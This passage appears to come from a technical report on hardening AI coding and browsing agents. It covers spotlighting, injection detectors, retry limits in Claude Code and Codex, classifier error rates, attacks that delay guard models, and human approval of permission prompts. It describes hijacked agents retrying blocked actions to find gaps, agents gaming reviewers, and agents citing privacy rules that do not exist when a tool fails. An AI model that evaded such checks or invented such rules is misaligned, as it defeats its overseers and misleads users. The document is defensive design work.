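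Hines and colleagues advised against marking untrusted text with symbols only at its beginning and end, because an attacker who knows the symbols can imitate them. They recommended assuming that the system message has leaked and choosing new random symbols for each call.

Newer work has reduced confidence in spotlighting. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 51.5% of attacks succeeded with symbols around the text, compared with 54.5% without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study in which attackers who adapted to spotlighting beat it more than 95% of the time.

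*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that spotlighting, which marks outside text, worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical attack phrases. If so, the model may have learned little about which text to trust. Spotlighting takes little effort and can still stop careless attacks, but a team shouldn't count on it against attackers who study the system.

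### Whether false warnings teach agents to ignore true ones

People tend to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. Whether agents do the same is an open question, because none of the studies above varied the number of false warnings an agent had received before a true one.

The question matters because most warnings may well be false. Suppose that one page in a thousand contains an attack. With the error rates of BrowseSafe-Guard in the withholding test, 100,000 pages would produce about 95 true alarms and 6,900 false ones, so only one alarm in 74 would be true. Even with the much lower error rates of PromptArmor using GPT-4.1, it would be about one in seven. (The clean pages in *BrowseSafe++* are probably harder than average, since most were copies of pages that a filter had flagged, with the injection taken out.)

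The comparison with people only partly fits. A model's weights don't change while it works, so a new session starts with no memory of earlier false alarms unless the harness stores one. Within a long session, though, the earlier warnings and the harmless results that came with them can remain in the context, and the model might pick up the pattern. Training a model on many such sessions could also teach it to disregard warnings.

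Agents sometimes discount a warning for good reasons. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes an agent that disregarded a forged compliance notice because the notice was marked as unverified. The agent was judging a single message, so this example doesn't show how repeated warnings affect agents.

A team can test whether false warnings make its own agent less cautious. The team starts each run from the same saved state, inserts zero, five or twenty false warnings, and then presents a flagged attack. It should repeat the test with a flagged result that is harmless and necessary, because repeated warnings might instead make the agent too cautious to finish its work.

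### Choosing a response for each kind of message

The inventory can guide the choice. Withholding suits results that the agent can replace, such as one web page among many. Removal suits a crash report that the agent needs, if the outsider's part is clearly separate. If the report has fixed fields, placeholders like AIOpsShield's are more reliable than a detector. A warning is reasonable when the agent needs the full text and can do little harm with it.

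When a detector raises an alarm, a harness could also pass on the suspect result with a warning and block any step that installs software or sends data out until the user approves it. Those steps would stay blocked even if the agent ignored the warning, and a false alarm would delay them but not remove any content. Unlike the rule that lowers an agent's privileges to those of the text's author, this would apply only after an alarm. None of the studies above tested this combination. It would not stop attacks that the detector misses, so the limits on the most harmful steps need to apply even without an alarm.

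## Limiting retries and calling in a human

An agent may retry after a refusal, so the harness needs a rule for how many retries to allow. Ending the session at the first refusal would make long tasks impractical and would let anyone who can trigger a refusal stop the agent. Unlimited retries are also risky, because each new attempt at a harmful action gives the classifier another chance to miss it.

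Anthropic has published a 17% miss rate for actions that go beyond what the user wanted. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be 43% for three such actions and 98% for twenty. Real attempts are not independent, and neither are repeated runs of one test scenario, but an agent that changes the command each time is not repeating the same test.

### Limits in Claude Code and Codex

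When Anthropic first described auto mode, the harness stopped the model and called in the user after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total. If no user was present, it terminated the run. The limits are still the same, and users can't change them. But according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation as of late November 2026, an unattended run that reaches a limit now continues without executing the blocked action.

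The September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* page already had this rule and explained how the two counts work. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive refusals. The total count persists for the whole session and resets only when it triggers a fallback.

The change makes unattended runs harder to stop. The agent can finish the parts of a task that no rule forbids, and an outsider can't end the run by provoking refusals. But a hijacked agent can also keep looking for a gap in the rules, because the limit no longer ends its run. A team that wants such a run to end has to set its own limit, for example on running time or the number of refusals.

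In Codex, as of May 2026, the harness interrupts the agent's turn after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues say this makes Codex less likely to game the reviewer. A moving window suits long tasks better than a running total because old refusals drop out of it, whereas a long enough Claude Code session will reach that tool's limit of 20 total refusals by chance. If Codex's refusals came independently at the roughly 1% rate of OpenAI's internal use, the chance of 10 in any given 50 reviews would be less than one in a billion, so reaching that limit is good evidence that something unusual is happening.

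Missing verdicts need to be handled separately, because a reviewer's failure is not evidence about the agent's behaviour. Claude Code leaves a denial out of both denial counts if another safety check refused the classifier's own request. According to Anthropic, when a review on its servers returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action and can stop the turn after ten such responses in a row.

### How often the classifier is wrong

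If Anthropic's false positive rate of 0.4% applies independently to every harmless action the classifier checks, the chance of at least one false block in *n* such actions is 1 − 0.996^*n*.

| Event | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false block in 100 harmless actions | 1 − 0.996^100 | 33% |
| Harmless actions needed, on average, for 20 false blocks | 20 / 0.004 | 5,000 |
| Three given harmless actions in a row all blocked | 0.004^3 | about 1 in 16 million |

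On these assumptions, false blocks are common enough that they must not end a session, but they should almost never exhaust a limit.

The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, asking an agent to clean up a pull request does not authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history.

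The classifier's fast first stage blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding a second stage, which reasons about the actions the first one flags, lowered the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

These figures describe the classifier at launch, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By September 2026 it ran on Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic had strengthened it after a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It has not published a new false positive rate for ordinary work, so the calculations above may be out of date.

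*Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) independently tested the early classifier on 253 actions that followed from deliberately ambiguous requests. It found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic's, particularly because auto mode doesn't send file edits inside the project to the classifier. Because the requests were chosen to be hard, the result is better evidence of where the classifier fails than of how often it fails.

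### Why false blocks cluster

The sums hold only if false blocks are independent, but Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. For example, if nobody has listed a company's file server as trusted, every upload to it may look like a leak.

A modest correlation between false blocks makes a run of three much more likely. If the agent tries something similar after one false block, and each further attempt has a 50% chance of another, a run of three starts at about one harmless action in 1,000 (0.004 × 0.5 × 0.5) rather than one in 16 million.

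*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one reason for such correlation. A common command for cleaning and rebuilding a project may delete only temporary files in one workspace but source code in another, depending on the build file it reads. A reviewer that sees only the command can't tell the two cases apart. Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks, each with a harmless twin that had the same request and command. Reviewers that relied on the text blocked dangerous commands and their harmless twins alike. If such a reviewer wrongly blocks a command, resending it is unlikely to help.

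Changing a blocked command sometimes helps. For example, auto mode blocks a forced delete when the classifier can't tell which folder a variable stands for, and lifts the block once the agent writes out the exact path. A harness could therefore return the logged decision for an identical retry without a new review, and stop an agent that keeps repeating the same command. It would review a changed command again but still count it towards the limit.

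The independence assumption fails when someone provokes refusals on purpose. If planted text leads an agent to attempt a forbidden repair several times, every refusal is correct, and a false positive rate measured on ordinary work doesn't predict how soon the agent will reach the limit. It would help if the harness recorded what the agent had read before each refusal, so that a person could see that the refusals all came after the agent read the same web page.

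### Attacks that delay the guard model

An outsider can also stop an agent by keeping its guard model busy. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that text planted in material that agents read can make guard models reason much longer before giving a verdict. An agent that has to wait for the verdict can do nothing until it arrives.

In tests of the guard models alone, the planted text increased the amount of reasoning by a factor of 13 to 63. In running systems, the worst delay was 148 times the normal one, with a single check taking more than 12 minutes. The average delay in the same system was 1.6 to 10 times normal, depending on where the text entered.

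The researchers also tried a limit of 30 seconds per check on a web agent with ten shopping tasks. Without an attack, the agent completed five tasks. Under attack, when the harness blocked every action whose check timed out, it refused 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks. When the harness allowed those actions instead, the agent completed six tasks, but in one of them it submitted a payment after ten checks had timed out. Ten tasks are too few to distinguish three successes from five, but the 34 refusals show a clear effect.

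In a system where several agents shared one guard model, planted text read by one agent reduced the others' throughput by 23.3% and made them wait about two minutes. Planted text also caused a coding agent that rated the risk of its own actions to give false ratings of medium and high risk, which could block legitimate work.

Zhou and colleagues considered three defences and found none sufficient:

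- A common injection filter gave the planted text a probability of less than 0.1% of being an attack.
- A cap on the guard's output ended the long reasoning but left the harness without a verdict, so it still had to allow or block the action blindly.
- More capable guard models sometimes reasoned even longer.

A guard model trained to give very short verdicts did better. It produced long answers only when the researchers also forced it to continue past its normal stopping point, which an outsider who can only plant text presumably could not do.

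The researchers did not test the guards in Claude Code or Codex. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode should be harder to delay, because it never receives tool results and its first stage outputs only yes or no. The Codex reviewer does receive tool results, so it may be more exposed.

After a timeout, a harness could apply fixed rules that still allow reading and reversible edits inside the project while holding payments and messages to outsiders. Giving each agent its own share of the guard's time would also keep one poisoned page from delaying the other agents. Neither measure prevents the delay itself, and nobody seems to have tested them against this attack.

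### Agents that stop without a refusal

An agent can also stop when nothing has blocked it. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) describes cases in which a tool reports success but returns an empty or malformed result. The agent then tells the user it can't answer because of a privacy rule or a missing authorisation, although no such rule exists in its instructions or tool descriptions.

Retry limits can't catch these cases, because the harness has not refused anything. The false explanation may also lead the user to accept the supposed rule and never look for the broken tool. Tools can reduce the risk by returning an explicit message such as "No matching records" instead of an empty result. The harness can also attach its own list of refusals to the agent's report, so a user who reads about a privacy rule can see that the harness never applied one.

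### Protective actions that should stay available

In the August 2026 test that Willison describes, auto mode blocked an agent's attempt to stop a harmful process. So a team has to decide which protective actions should stay available after repeated refusals.

Allowing anything the agent describes as a clean-up would be dangerous. According to Anthropic, auto mode once stopped Claude from killing processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running containers) in a company cluster. In another incident at the company, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

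Auto mode's default rules already contain a narrower permission, which lets Claude delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session. The same idea could work for processes. The harness would record each process the agent starts and provide a stop command that accepts only those processes. Even if an attacker tricked the agent into using the command, the damage would be limited to the agent's own work.

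The table applies this test to other protective actions. It rests on reasoning, not on experiments.

| Protective action | Damage if someone provokes it without cause | Available without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a process that the harness recorded the agent starting | The agent loses some of its own work | Yes |
| Pause the agent's own container | The work waits | Yes |
| Send the user a fixed alert | An unnecessary interruption | Yes, with a limit on how often |
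| Stop a process that somebody else started | A colleague or customer loses work | No |
| Delete suspicious files | The user may lose data or evidence | No |
| Revoke a password or key | Other systems may stop working | No, but the agent can alert the key's owner |

Pausing the container is probably the best of these for a suspected attack. It also halts processes that a hostile program started inside the container, even if they are missing from the harness's list, and it leaves evidence for a person to examine. But it can't take back anything the program has already sent out.

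### How well people judge permission requests

When an agent reaches a limit and must ask the user, the outcome depends on how carefully the user looks. The most relevant evidence is a study Anthropic published in August 2026, for which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

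Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode had allowed. The remaining cells can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person approve each command in addition to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain is small because the testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The 5% represents just six refusals, but chance would rarely produce a gap this large (Fisher's exact test, *p* < 0.01).

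#### Limits of the comparison

The study is good evidence that people who approve a stream of routine prompts will usually miss a dangerous one. It is weaker evidence of how carefully people protect their own systems, because the testers' own code and data were not at risk. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen in a test environment.

The comparison also measures only how many dangerous commands each side caught, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Auto mode's low false positive rate in the earlier sample suggests that it doesn't do this, but Anthropic gives no false positive rate for this study.

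More importantly for retry limits, the study did not test the fallback. Its testers saw an ordinary prompt among many, whereas a user called in after three refusals sees a rare prompt about an action that a classifier has already rejected, and may look at it more carefully. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In everyday use, people reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

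Neither comparison is conclusive. Testers who approved prompts without reading them may have been more likely to reach 50, and users may reject a plan because they prefer another design. A direct test would show people the same dangerous command either as a routine prompt or after three refusals.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the study, but users mostly choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

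Asking people to write rules in advance is not clearly better. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants' own rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

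### What the person needs to see

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research on permission prompts, which found that showing people a request doesn't ensure they understand it. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Their approval decisions depended on what the action could affect, its risk, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. The researchers recommend that requests make the consequences easier to review and state whether the user can reverse them.

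It is often hard to tell from a command's text what it will do. Caper, the system that Wu and colleagues built, runs each command in a container without network access and holds back the output. It then gives a reviewer a short report of what the command did, such as files changed, secrets read and connections attempted. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the container to its earlier state. In one example, the agent ran a script that supposedly checked a project's libraries. The raw record of its activity was 165 KB long, but a 3.4 KB report showed that the script had read a file of credentials and tried to contact outside addresses.

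When harmful behaviour was hidden inside a tool, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the matching harmless tasks. The reviewer was a model, so these tests don't show that people would decide better with such a report. Caper also can't undo anything outside the container, which rules it out for payments and emails.

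The invented example below shows what a request might look like for a person called in after several refusals. It uses the rebuild command described above.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Your request | Rebuild the project |
| Proposed action | The rebuild command, in full |
| Observed effects | Deletes 212 source files and the project's history |
| Reversible? | Yes, until you approve. Afterwards only from a backup |
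| Earlier refusals | 3, all for deleting files outside the build folder |
| Read just before | The project's build file, last changed by an outside contributor |

As with refusals, ordinary code should fill in these fields and keep outsiders' words out of them as far as possible.

#### The answers a person can give

Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. A user who refuses the rebuild may want the agent to try a safer command, or may not want it to delete anything at all. With a single "No" button, the agent has to guess which the user meant. They also warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue, so a harness shouldn't turn them into a standing permission.

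In auto mode, users can set some limits in conversation. If a user tells Claude not to push code, the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. The classifier rereads the ban from the conversation at each check, so compaction can remove it. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must hold. An approval normally covers one action and must name what makes that action dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent will overwrite.

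Once the agent reaches the limit, approving the action in the prompt also resumes auto mode. A user who thinks the action is safe but has begun to doubt the agent might prefer to approve it and keep reviewing the next ones, so a harness could offer that as a separate choice.

#### When nobody answers

In auto mode, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal before running a command that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. The prompt has a two-minute countdown, which the user can stop by pressing any key. If the time runs out, Claude Code denies the command and sends Claude instructions on what to do instead, so the session continues. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further such commands immediately until the user sends a new message.

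Treating silence as a refusal makes sense for a request to delete a folder, because the folder will still be there when the user returns. It would be the wrong default for a request to stop a harmful process, which keeps running while the prompt goes unanswered. In that case, the harness could pause the agent's container when the prompt times out and let the user decide what to delete or restart.
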